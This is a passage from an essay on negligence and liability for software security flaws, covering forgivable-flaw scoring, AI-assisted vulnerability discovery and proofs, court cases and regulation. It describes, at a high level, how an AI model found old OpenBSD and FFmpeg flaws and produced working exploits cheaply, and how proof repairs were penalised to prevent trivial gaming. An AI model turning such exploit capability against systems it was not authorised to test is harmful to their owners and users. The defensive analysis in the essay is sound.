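| Output encoding | Converting special characters into a harmless form | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (easy) |
| Reduce the attack surface | Removing features and entry points | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 (medium) |
| Enforcement by conversion | Forcing input into a fixed type, such as a number | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 (medium) |
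| Sandbox or jail | Limiting what the program can reach | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 (medium) |
| Secure programming | Following safe coding habits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 (medium) |
| Compilation or build hardening | Using protections in the tools that build the program | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 (medium) |
| Separation of privilege | Dividing access rights between users and components | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 (medium) |
| Libraries or frameworks | Using vetted code instead of writing one's own | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 (medium) |
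| Secure architecture and design | Planning the product's structure for security | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 (hard) |
| Language selection | Choosing a language that prevents memory errors | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 (hard) |

Enforcement by conversion is cheap and technically simple, and scores medium only because few developers know about it. If it became common knowledge, its total would fall to 3, and some forgivable flaws would become unforgivable without any change in the technology. Dyeing the phenol in *Roe* was also a cheap but little-known precaution.

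The NCSC illustrates the method with an anonymised SQL injection flaw, which an attacker could use without an account and which rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Comparing the code before and after the repair showed three changes:

| Change in the repaired version | Mitigation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A safer SQL library replaced commands built from users' input | Libraries or frameworks | 6 (medium) |
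| The developer removed a function that took input from users | Reduce the attack surface | 5 (medium) |
| The program now clears variables before using them | Input validation | 3 (easy) |

The flaw was difficult to find, but one of the three mitigations was easy, so the flaw is rated "unforgivable". This seems right, because a developer who had used the safer library from the start would never have needed to find the flaw. However, the scores are for adopting each mitigation at the beginning, and the NCSC warns that adding one to a finished product costs far more.

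The method gives some strange results. The only mitigation it lists for a password written into the program is secure architecture and design, which is hard, so a developer who left one there would apparently be forgiven. Yet the mistake is not hard to avoid, and Christey had put it on his list. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers, also counts as forgivable if an analyst considers only the listed mitigation, libraries or frameworks. But output encoding, a standard defence against it, is easy. The verdict depends a lot on which mitigations the analyst picks, and the two sides in a lawsuit would pick different ones.

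A larger limitation is that the method assesses the flaw and not the developer's conduct. A careful team may make one easily avoided mistake in a million lines of code, and a careless team may happen to leave only flaws that were hard to avoid. A company that knew of a forgivable flaw and ignored it for a year would have no excuse. In terms of Learned Hand's formula, the scores for cost and feasibility roughly measure the burden of a precaution, but the method does not measure the probability or size of the harm. The same mistake therefore gets the same rating in a video game and in a hospital's drug pump. The NCSC suggests further research on severity, the product's role, and whether being unaware of a flaw is itself unforgivable.

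The method has no legal force, and its stated purpose is to start a discussion with software companies. An expert witness could still use it as evidence of what developers generally knew by January 2025. The method does not concern the people who run the software, so SC Media's *UK agency floats plan to overhaul vulnerability classifications* was wrong to report that administrators could be forgiven for not patching forgivable flaws. A flaw that was hard to prevent can be just as dangerous as an easily prevented one once attackers know about it.

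### New flaws of old types

A zero-day is new to the software's maker, but it usually belongs to a class of flaw that programmers have known about for decades. The FFmpeg flaw is an out-of-bounds write, in which the program writes outside the memory set aside for the data. This class is first on MITRE's 2023 list. The OpenBSD flaw involves a null pointer, a reference to a place in memory that does not exist, which is number 12. The developers certainly knew about both classes, though not about these two instances.

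A developer who says after an attack that nobody knew about the flaw usually means that particular flaw, not the type of flaw. The House of Lords rejected a similar argument about the exploding lamp in *Hughes*. But the developer was not necessarily careless, since programmers knew that null pointers were dangerous and still nobody found the one in OpenBSD for 27 years.

A flaw seems to have been avoidable if the developer could have guarded against its whole class at reasonable cost. SQL injection meets this test because a safe library keeps a visitor's text separate from the database's commands, so the developer doesn't have to imagine any particular attack. Memory errors are harder to prevent. Languages such as Rust rule out most of them, but converting an old product is slow, and the NCSC points out that the Chrome browser has millions of lines in C++, which lacks these protections. Some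 partial measures are cheaper. Microsoft banned a group of unsafe functions, including one that copies text without checking whether it fits, and the NCSC attributes a 41% reduction in vulnerabilities between Windows XP and Windows Vista to the ban.

A company that starts a new program in a memory-unsafe language has less excuse than one that maintains code from 1998. Memory errors can still occur in a safe language, because programs that deal directly with hardware have to switch off some of its protections. Carlini and colleagues report one such error.

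Tying the class to a precaution also limits how broadly a plaintiff can describe it. "Improper input validation" is number 6 on MITRE's list, and a lawyer could fit many attacks under it. Asking whether the developer should have used the SQL library is more useful than asking whether it should have expected bad input.

Occasionally a whole class of flaw is new. In a format string flaw, a program passes a user's text to a function that treats certain symbols in it as instructions, which can let an attacker read or change the program's memory. Christey noted that these flaws were quite rare in 2001 and well known by 2007, so one found in 2001 would not have been unforgivable, even if someone could find it in five minutes. A court that blamed a developer for a format string flaw in 2001 would be judging the developer by later knowledge, which is the mistake Denning warned about in *Roe*.

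### How AI changes the calculation

Before 2026, finding a flaw as obscure as the one in OpenBSD took scarce experts and a lot of luck. Carlini and colleagues used a simple procedure. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies then worked on different files, starting with the highest-ranked. Each copy read the code for possible flaws and ran the program to test them. A final copy checked whether the reported flaws were real and important.

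About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the old flaw. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. The run that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers note that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The burden of the precaution was therefore the cost of the whole search, though a plaintiff's lawyer might tell a jury that $50 would have prevented the attack.

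The model had an advantage with memory errors, because existing tools reliably detect when a program misuses its memory. These tools rarely detect logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. An online shop that refunds the same order twice has a logic bug, but nothing crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. That is encouraging for small companies, which are unlikely to build anything elaborate.

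AI has also made it much easier to prove that a program lacks certain flaws. Unlike testing, a proof can cover every input at once. Such proofs used to take years of expert work. The one for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about twenty person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner called Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Comparing the two projects slightly overstates the improvement, because the seL4 proof also covered whether the software did what its designers intended.

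*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project worked. The libraries already had fuzz tests, short programs that call the library with random data. The researchers combined each test with its library into one program and automatically generated a mathematical statement that this program does not crash on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, and a separate proof checker verified it. When Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the statement for the repaired version. The researchers penalised these repairs to discourage Claude from rewriting a program so that it trivially could not crash. The project covered 239 tests and uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes would trigger.

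A proof covers only the statement it proves. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that reads data in pieces. Its fuzz test opens some data, reads once and closes it, and the proof that this never crashes is correct. Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice, which the library's rules allow. Only 24 bytes remain for the second read, but the library checks the request against the full 64 and returns 40, including 16 bytes from beyond the end, so the "verified" library still has a vulnerability. Lim and colleagues propose tests that cover every permitted sequence of calls, and have written them for 29 libraries, though it is harder to prove anything about these tests. A developer with the narrower kind of proof has good evidence that it took care over the crashes the proof rules out, but would be careless to treat the proof as a reason to stop looking for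 other flaws.

Cheaper searching lowers the burden B in Hand's formula. The software company in the earlier example has a 1% chance of a break-in and an expected loss, P × L, of $50,000. It can reasonably skip a thorough code review that costs $400,000, but if AI brings the price down to $10,000, skipping it becomes careless, even though the code and the danger haven't changed. Even a review with only a 50% chance of finding the flaw would be worth the $10,000, because it would save $25,000 on average. With a 10% chance, it would save only $5,000, and the company could reasonably skip it.

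P may rise above 1%, since attackers can use the same models. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning. If P rose to 3%, P × L would be $150,000, and the company would have to pay for precautions that it could previously refuse.

The date matters here, as it did in *Roe*. A developer that skipped a $400,000 review in 2024 doesn't become negligent because a similar review costs $10,000 in 2026. Most companies also could not have bought this particular search at any price in April 2026, because Anthropic at first released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers. A court would have to find out which tools a company of that kind could get at the time and whether using them had become customary.

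### The cost of fixing what a search finds

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone has confirmed it, written and tested a repair, and got users to install it. This work has not become easier as quickly as searching has. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Expert reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they checked, so false alarms do not seem to be the main reason so few were patched. But checking is slow, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a backlog that remained in September. Maintainers are receiving more reports than before, so Anthropic considers their workload when it contacts them.

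These costs belong in B as well. If the company in the example expects to spend $45,000 dealing with what the $10,000 review finds, the total is $55,000, and the review is optional again. This argument is easy to abuse, because a company can always predict that repairs will be expensive. It is more convincing from a developer who has searched for flaws and can show what the repairs cost.

Repairs and other changes to software can also cause problems. The FFmpeg mistake dates from 2003 but only became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. Christey found that rushed patches often close one route into a program but leave closely related ones open. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. A hospital therefore has good reason to test a patch before installing it on machines that keep patients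 alive.

Waiting has become riskier, however, since attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it repairs. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic turned a known Linux flaw into a working attack in under a day, for less than $2,000. A developer with hundreds of unrepaired flaws can't fix them all at once, and the law doesn't require it to. The developer can fix the most dangerous ones first, and switch off or isolate the affected features while it tests the repairs.

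## How courts and regulators judge security failures

Courts and regulators rarely decide a case on whether the attack was sophisticated and unexpected, as companies often say it was. They have paid more attention to how long the weakness had been known, how cheaply the company could have dealt with it, and whether an unrelated legal rule blocks the claim.

### The Morris worm

In one early computer-crime case, nobody disputes that the outcome surprised the defendant. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate that security on computer networks was inadequate. He intended the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed.

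Morris knew that several copies on one machine would slow it down and eventually crash it, so he made the worm check whether each computer already had a copy. But a programmer could have kept the worm out by making a computer falsely report that it did. Morris therefore had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that report. A computer checked 700 times would end up with about 100 extra copies. Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer. He also expected the copies to disappear when computers were shut down, typically every week or two, but they built up much faster than that.

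Computers crashed or froze at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

A Cornell commission found no evidence that Morris had intended the worm to replicate uncontrollably, according to *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (Comer, 1989). But it concluded that he had shown "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences, according to *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989). The findings are consistent because Morris had foreseen that extra copies would crash computers and built a safeguard against it, but then weakened the safeguard on the basis of a guess. He was wrong about the extent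 of the harm, but the House of Lords had held in *Hughes* that a defendant need not foresee the extent.

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against breaking into computers. The law punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris appealed, arguing that he had never meant to stop anyone from using a computer and that "intentionally" applied to the loss as well as the access. The Second Circuit ruled that the word applied only to the access, mainly because Congress had changed the law's wording. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version put "intentionally" before the access only. Congress had wanted to protect people who stumble into somebody else's files, and Morris had broken in on purpose. His sentence of three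 years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine stood.

Congress has since split this part of the law into three offences, covering damage caused intentionally, recklessly, or with neither state of mind. Whether the offender expected the damage can now affect how serious the crime is, but someone who deliberately breaks into a computer can still be guilty even if they didn't expect any. The rule is less useful against a developer whose AI agent breaks in without being told to, because the developer may not have intended any access at all.

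### Common practice as evidence

Courts and regulators usually ask whether a company that suffered a security failure took reasonable care. Companies often answer that they did what everyone else in the industry did. Learned Hand considered this defence in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before he set out his formula for negligence.

In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage, at about midnight on 8 March. A gale came up the next day, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of "fresh to strong" winds on the evening of the 8th, but neither tug had a working radio. Four other tows had gone into the breakwater that afternoon, partly because of a milder forecast in the morning. The master of the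 *Montrose* testified that he would have gone in too if he had heard the evening report.

The storm therefore surprised the masters, who might have been blameless if the court had considered only what they could see from the deck. Hand asked whether the tugs should have carried radios. A suitable set cost little and was fairly reliable. The tugs' owner replied that tug companies did not generally supply them. Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to prudence, but wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He added that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The tugs' owner had to share the losses with the owner of the barges, which were leaky and had pumps that failed.

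Lawyers often cite the case for the rule that a whole industry can be negligent, but Hand found no general custom about radios. Some tugs had them and some did not, and he concluded that the owners who carried them were right and the others "too slack". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) overstates the facts when it describes going without a radio as common practice at the time. A plaintiff will find it much easier to show that a company lagged behind some of its competitors than that every company in the industry was careless. But courts have also adopted the broader rule, so a software company cannot excuse skipping a test by showing that its competitors skipped it too.

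### Three disputes over reasonable security

In the United States, much of the law on security failures comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency. The FTC has no general statute on data security, so it relies on a 1914 ban on unfair business practices. A practice is now unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. This test resembles Hand's formula, since it compares the likely harm with the cost of preventing it.

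The hotel company Wyndham challenged this approach after hackers broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that they took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. According to the FTC's complaint, Wyndham kept card numbers in readable text, had no firewalls at critical points, and let hotels connect to its network with default passwords. One hotel used "micros" as both the username and the password for a system made by Micros.

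In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the hotel company Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies what security it expected. A federal appeals court held that the statute gave Wyndham enough notice that its conduct might be unlawful. The FTC had also published a guide to protecting customers' data in 2007, before the first attack on Wyndham. The court said that after the second attack, Wyndham should certainly have realised its security might be inadequate. Wyndham also warned that if the FTC could regulate data security, it could sue supermarkets that fail to sweep up banana peels. The court replied that the attacks had affected 619,000 Wyndham customers, and that a supermarket where that many people slipped would hardly deserve immunity.

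The court ruled only on whether the case could go ahead, and Wyndham then settled. It agreed to run a security programme with yearly audits of its card data for up to 20 years, and paid no fine. The decision shows why repeated attacks damage a defendant's case. Even if the first break-in was a surprise, it revealed weaknesses in Wyndham's network, and the hackers used similar methods each time.

The FTC did worse against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory. In 2005 someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music files, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program also shared the manager's documents folder, which contained a file with personal information about 9,300 patients. Tiversa, a security company, found the file in 2008 and told LabMD about it while offering to sell its services. LabMD declined and removed LimeWire, and Tiversa later gave the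 file to the FTC. LabMD apparently didn't notice LimeWire for almost three years, but the FTC believed that proper monitoring and staff training would have revealed it.

An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint because nobody had shown that the exposure had harmed any patient or was likely to. The commissioners reversed the decision and ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonable" security programme. LabMD had stopped its testing business in 2014, partly because of the dispute. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another federal appeals court threw out the order. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent, but held that the order did not require or prohibit anything specific, so no court could enforce it fairly. The FTC now writes more detailed orders, which may require measures such as encryption or access controls.

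LabMD won on grounds unrelated to whether the leak was foreseeable, but the case shows a weakness in "reasonable security" as a standard. Although a court can usually decide after an attack whether a particular omission was careless, a company can learn very little from the standard about which precautions to take beforehand.

The standard was easier to apply to Equifax, a credit-reporting company that holds financial records on most American adults. In 2017 attackers got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, free software that Equifax used for a website where people dispute errors in their credit records. The main events were:

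1. On 7 March, the makers of Struts announced the flaw and released a patch.
2. On 8 March, the US government's computer emergency team warned Equifax about it.
3. On 9 March, Equifax told its staff to install the patch within 48 hours. Nobody patched the dispute website.
4. On 15 March, Equifax scanned its network for vulnerable systems and missed this one.
5. On 13 May, attackers began using the flaw to get into the company's databases.
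6. On 29 July, Equifax renewed an expired certificate on a device that inspected network traffic. The device started working properly again, and staff noticed the attack.

Attackers stole the data of about 147 million people from Equifax. The company had known about the flaw for 66 days before the attackers began exploiting it, and the patch was free. Equifax had ordered the repair and believed that no vulnerable systems remained. But an internal audit in 2015 had found thousands of unpatched vulnerabilities and described the company's patching process as an honour system, so Equifax should have known that an emailed instruction might not be enough. In 2019 it agreed to pay at least $575 million, and possibly up to $700 million, to settle with the FTC, another federal agency and most of the states.

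None of these organisations faced a wholly new kind of attack. That may partly reflect which cases regulators choose. An agency with limited staff will prefer to pursue a company that ignored a patch over one that lost data through an obscure zero-day, so the published cases probably make security failures look more avoidable than they are.

### Why software makers often escape

Equifax and Wyndham used software badly. Fewer claims have succeeded against companies that write faulty software, but this has little to do with courts believing that flaws are unforeseeable.

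Software makers can often rely on their contracts for protection, since most software comes with terms that offer it "as is" and reject or limit liability for losses. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes this as part of a "liability wall" around software. Makers of physical goods once used similar disclaimers, but American courts stopped enforcing many of them during the twentieth century. The main complaint against software disclaimers is that customers who click through the terms usually have no chance to negotiate. The argument for them is that a $50 program may run in a corner shop or a stock exchange, and a seller who had to cover every customer's losses could not sell it for $50. A disclaimer cannot normally bind people outside the contract, so it is less useful when an AI agent damages a stranger's systems.

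Under the economic loss rule, people who have no contract with a software maker generally cannot sue it in negligence for a loss of money alone. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that people can recover lost wages and medical bills that result from a physical injury, but courts often dismiss claims for lost profits alone. For example, a factory owner can sue for damage to the building if faulty software makes a machine explode, but may have no negligence claim if the software only stops the machine for a week, even though the loss from the stoppage could be larger and just as foreseeable.

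Courts give two main reasons for the rule. The first is that financial losses spread widely, so a small mistake could lead to almost unlimited liability. When a port's computers fail, for example, the shipping companies lose money, and so do their customers and the cafés where the dockers eat. The second is that companies can divide these risks in advance by contract. This second reason doesn't apply well to a person whose data is stolen from a company they never chose to deal with, and Choi describes data-breach cases as a notable exception to the rule.

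*Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) began after thieves stole personal and financial information about 62,000 current and former employees of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a large hospital group, and used some of it to file false tax returns. The employees said UPMC had made them hand over this information and then failed to encrypt it properly or set up adequate firewalls. The lower courts dismissed the claim, partly because of the economic loss rule.

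Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reversed this decision. It first held that an employer who collects sensitive data and stores it on an internet-connected computer must take reasonable care to protect it. UPMC argued that the thieves were responsible, but the court answered that this sort of crime was a foreseeable result of poor security. It then held that Pennsylvania's economic loss rule depends on where the duty comes from. If the duty exists only because of a contract, the plaintiff has to sue under the contract. UPMC's duty existed whether or not a contract mentioned it, so the employees could sue in negligence for purely financial losses. UPMC later settled for about $2.65 million, without a trial on whether its security had been careless.

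Other states apply the rule differently, and *Dittman* concerned an organisation that held people's data. The case therefore doesn't establish that anyone who loses money because of faulty software can sue the company that wrote it.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines is testing these limits in a lawsuit against CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers on 19 July 2024. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights. Gizmodo reports that Delta puts its losses at $550 million, although it saved $50 million on fuel.

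In its own analysis, CrowdStrike traced the crash to an update that used 21 inputs when the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. The program tried to read the twenty-first from memory it should not have touched. Earlier updates had accepted any value for that input, so the program never had to read it, and CrowdStrike's tests missed the problem. Out-of-bounds reads like this one are a well-known class of flaw, closely related to the out-of-bounds write in FFmpeg. CrowdStrike could reasonably say that it did not expect this particular crash. Delta argues that CrowdStrike did not need to expect it, because trying the update on a single machine would have revealed the fault.

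CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes the airline's claim that CrowdStrike released the update without "minimal testing" or "staged deployments". In a staged deployment, a company sends an update to a few machines first to see whether they fail. CrowdStrike had sent this update to all of its affected customers at once. Staging takes little effort and works against faults that nobody has imagined, so it is hard to excuse skipping it on the grounds that the fault was unforeseeable. Staging does delay protection against new attacks, which is the best argument for speed, but the first stage need not take long, and these computers crashed almost immediately.

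Delta alleges gross negligence, which Choi defines as a failure to use even slight care. This is harder to prove than ordinary negligence, but courts in many states will not let a contract limit liability for it. Avoiding such a limit could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Delta. According to 2LT International News, CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court either to find the case weak or to cap the damages at a few million dollars under Georgia law.

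In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike continue. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could try to prove gross negligence. The judge relied on Delta's specific allegation about testing the update on one computer. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was careless. Delta also claims computer trespass, meaning that CrowdStrike entered its systems without permission. According to ch-aviation, CrowdStrike replies that its subscription agreement authorised the updates and that Georgia law does not allow Delta's tort claims. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's annual report of March 2026, said the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

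Delta's own conduct will matter too. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta recovered slowly because its computer systems were outdated and it refused their help. If that is right, CrowdStrike may not be responsible for all of the $550 million, even if it caused the outage.

Passengers whose flights were late or cancelled also sued CrowdStrike for negligence, and a federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025. The court relied on a 1978 statute that deregulated the airlines and stopped states from applying their own laws to airline services. CrowdStrike quotes the court as saying that the statute applied even though the passengers had sued a software company instead of an airline. The court therefore did not have to decide whether CrowdStrike had been careless or could have foreseen the outage. The passengers' appeal was still pending in March 2026.

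Even without a judgment against it, CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses related to the outage over two financial years, after insurance. Such expenses give software companies some reason to test their updates, though the amount is much less than Delta alone says it lost.

### Duties that apply before an accident

A negligence claim requires an injury, so a company can sell insecure software for years before anyone can sue. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act instead sets requirements for the product itself, and covers most software and devices sold in the EU that can connect to a network or another device. The Act became law on 10 December 2024, its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements start on 11 December 2027.

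From then on, manufacturers must assess the security risks of each product and may not put it on the market with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". Under the Act, a vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions. The ban therefore does not cover purely theoretical weaknesses or zero-days that nobody has discovered.

If the Act covered only known vulnerabilities, manufacturers would benefit from not looking for them. Negligence law solves this problem with constructive knowledge, and the Act deals with it through separate duties to search. Manufacturers must test their products regularly, list the software components inside them, and check components from other companies. They must also fix vulnerabilities without delay, normally for at least five years after sale. A manufacturer that has not looked for flaws may have broken the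 law even if its product has none. Once the Act applies in full, manufacturers that violate its main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The reporting duties cover products already on sale. They begin when a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product:

| Deadline | What the manufacturer must send |
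|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of it | An early warning |
| 72 hours after learning of it | A fuller notification, including any steps taken to fix the problem |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | A final report |

Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The reports go to a national response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency. In 2023 dozens of security experts signed an open letter against an earlier draft of these rules, arguing that governments would hold a list of unrepaired flaws that spies and criminals would try to steal. The final text lets authorities delay passing on a report in some circumstances, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. The reporting duty helps other users protect themselves sooner, and it makes it harder for a manufacturer that stays silent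 after a first attack to claim that the second was a surprise.

British data-protection law also requires organisations to take security measures in advance. These must be appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can fine organisations that fail to take them. In October 2025 it fined Capita, an outsourcing company that administers pensions, £14 million over a 2023 breach that exposed the data of 6.6 million people.

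The attack began when an employee accidentally downloaded a malicious file. Capita's monitoring system raised an alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the computer, against its own target of one hour. By then the attackers had spread through the network. They later stole almost a terabyte of data and locked staff out of their systems.

The ICO accepted that the attack had taken place despite some defences, and it based its decision mostly on what Capita already knew. Capita had received at least three warnings that an attacker who took over one administrator's account could move easily between its systems. Its security team was understaffed and had missed its response targets for months. Capita had tested some systems for weaknesses only when it first installed them, and a business unit that found a problem did not necessarily tell the others. The ICO first proposed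 a fine of £45 million. It reduced this after considering Capita's improvements, its support for the people affected and its cooperation, and Capita agreed not to appeal.

An employee opening a malicious file is among the most foreseeable events in computer security. Capita could not have prevented every such mistake, but it could have limited the damage from one. The ICO reasoned much as Hand did about the barges' pumps in *The T.J. Hooper*. He accepted that a gale may open leaks that no inspection could have found, and thought barges needed working pumps for that reason.

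### Whether voluntary standards decide what is reasonable

Voluntary standards seem to offer companies a way to know in advance how much security is enough. NIST, for instance, publishes frameworks for managing security and AI risks, though no general law requires private companies to follow them. Kierans and colleagues argue that such standards already have legal force through tort law, because courts ask what reasonable practice would have been.

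This is right if it means that a jury may hear about the standard. A company that ignored a well-known framework will have to explain why, and one that followed it can offer that as evidence. Choi calls compliance persuasive evidence of reasonable care, though not automatic proof. A federal appeals court held in 2013 that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive", and one of the cases citing *The Tj Hooper* repeats the passage. An industry that writes its own standard can lag behind, as the tug owners did.

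Many standards are also too vague to settle a dispute. Choi points out that NIST, in its AI framework, lists broad aims such as safety and resilience, leaves the thresholds to "human judgment", and admits that experts do not agree on how to measure these aims. Two developers could both claim to follow the framework while doing very different amounts of testing. It would help a plaintiff most against a developer who had done almost nothing.

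Choi suggests that AI developers might fit better under the rule for doctors and lawyers, which judges them by the established customs of their profession and accepts minority schools of thought. Courts would then not have to choose between competing methods while the field is changing quickly. But if most developers skipped a useful test, skipping it would not count as negligence. Deferring to custom was tolerable for the anaesthetist in *Roe*, who had little influence over how manufacturers made ampoules. A few large companies largely set the customs of AI development, so they would be setting their own standard of care.

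Legislators can give a standard more weight than courts do. A 2018 Ohio law gives a company a defence to certain data breach claims if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Hyperdimensional considers a similar compromise for AI, in which meeting industry best practices would protect a developer from liability. This would make the law more predictable and give developers a reason to adopt the practices. But a developer could follow every practice and still ignore a danger it had found in its own tests. Such a law could avoid this by withdrawing protection from a developer who knew of a specific danger and did nothing about it.

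## How chemical safety rules deal with unknown hazards

A US company that handles large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must search for the ways its process could go wrong and write down what it finds. Skipping the search is a violation even if no accident happens, and the company cannot defend itself by saying that it knew of no danger. A similar duty would have required the factory in *Doughty* to find out what its covers did in molten cyanide before using them.

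The American rules are largely a response to a disaster in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, when about 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped from a chemical plant and killed an estimated 2,000 people within a short time. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, worried that something similar could happen in the United States, and it issued a process safety rule in 1992. This account of OSHA's response comes from *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot punish anyone.

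### What the process safety rule requires

The rule, whose current text is in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, has 14 elements. Four of them deal most directly with dangers that nobody has noticed yet:

1. Process safety information: the employer compiles written data on the chemicals, the technology and the equipment. This includes how stable the chemicals are when heated and what happens if someone mixes the wrong ones.
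2. Process hazard analysis: a team that includes someone who knows the process makes a structured, recorded search for ways it could go wrong. The employer has to act on the findings, and a team must update the analysis at least every five years.
3. Management of change: before altering the chemicals, equipment or procedures, the employer reviews in writing how the change affects safety. Replacing a part with an equivalent one does not count as a change.
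4. Incident investigation: the employer starts investigating within 48 hours if an incident caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have caused one.

OSHA requires the employer to finish compiling the information before the hazard analysis begins, which makes sense because a team can't usefully discuss a reaction that nobody has measured. But according to the CSB, the rule does not specify how detailed the chemical data must be, and it lets employers take the data from suppliers' safety sheets. OSHA warned in 1996 that these sheets do not always cover the dangers of mixing chemicals. The rule also doesn't tell the team to examine specific factors, such as how fast a reaction gives off heat, so a company can complete the paperwork and still miss the danger.

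Changes can also happen without anyone deciding to make them. CSB's *Management of Change* describes a refinery that lost electricity for two hours in 1998 and then had no steam for another ten. One of its drums was partly full of hot, tarry oil, which operators normally cooled by injecting steam. By the time the steam came back, oil had started to solidify in the pipe, and the operators could not get the steam in. Workers later opened the drum, believing the oil had cooled enough, but it was still hot enough to catch fire, and the fire killed six people. By then the staff were following an improvised procedure, which needed a safety review as much as a planned change would have.

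### T2 Laboratories

On 19 December 2007 an explosion destroyed T2 Laboratories, a small chemical company in Jacksonville, Florida. It killed four people, including one of the two owners, and injured 32, most of whom worked for neighbouring businesses. CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) estimates that the blast was equivalent to 1,400 pounds of TNT.

The owners, a chemical engineer and a chemist, had started out blending solvents. In 1998 a distributor asked them to make MCMT, a petrol additive. Neither had worked with reactive chemical processes, and they waited two years before agreeing. The chemist then worked out a method from old patents and ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor, which sometimes needed heating but never cooling.

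The production reactor held 2,450 gallons (about 9,300 litres). A reaction produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through the surface. A vessel that holds 9,300 times as much as another of the same shape is about 21 times as tall and wide, so it has about 1/21 as much surface for each litre. Heat that had escaped unnoticed from the glass reactor could build up in the large one.

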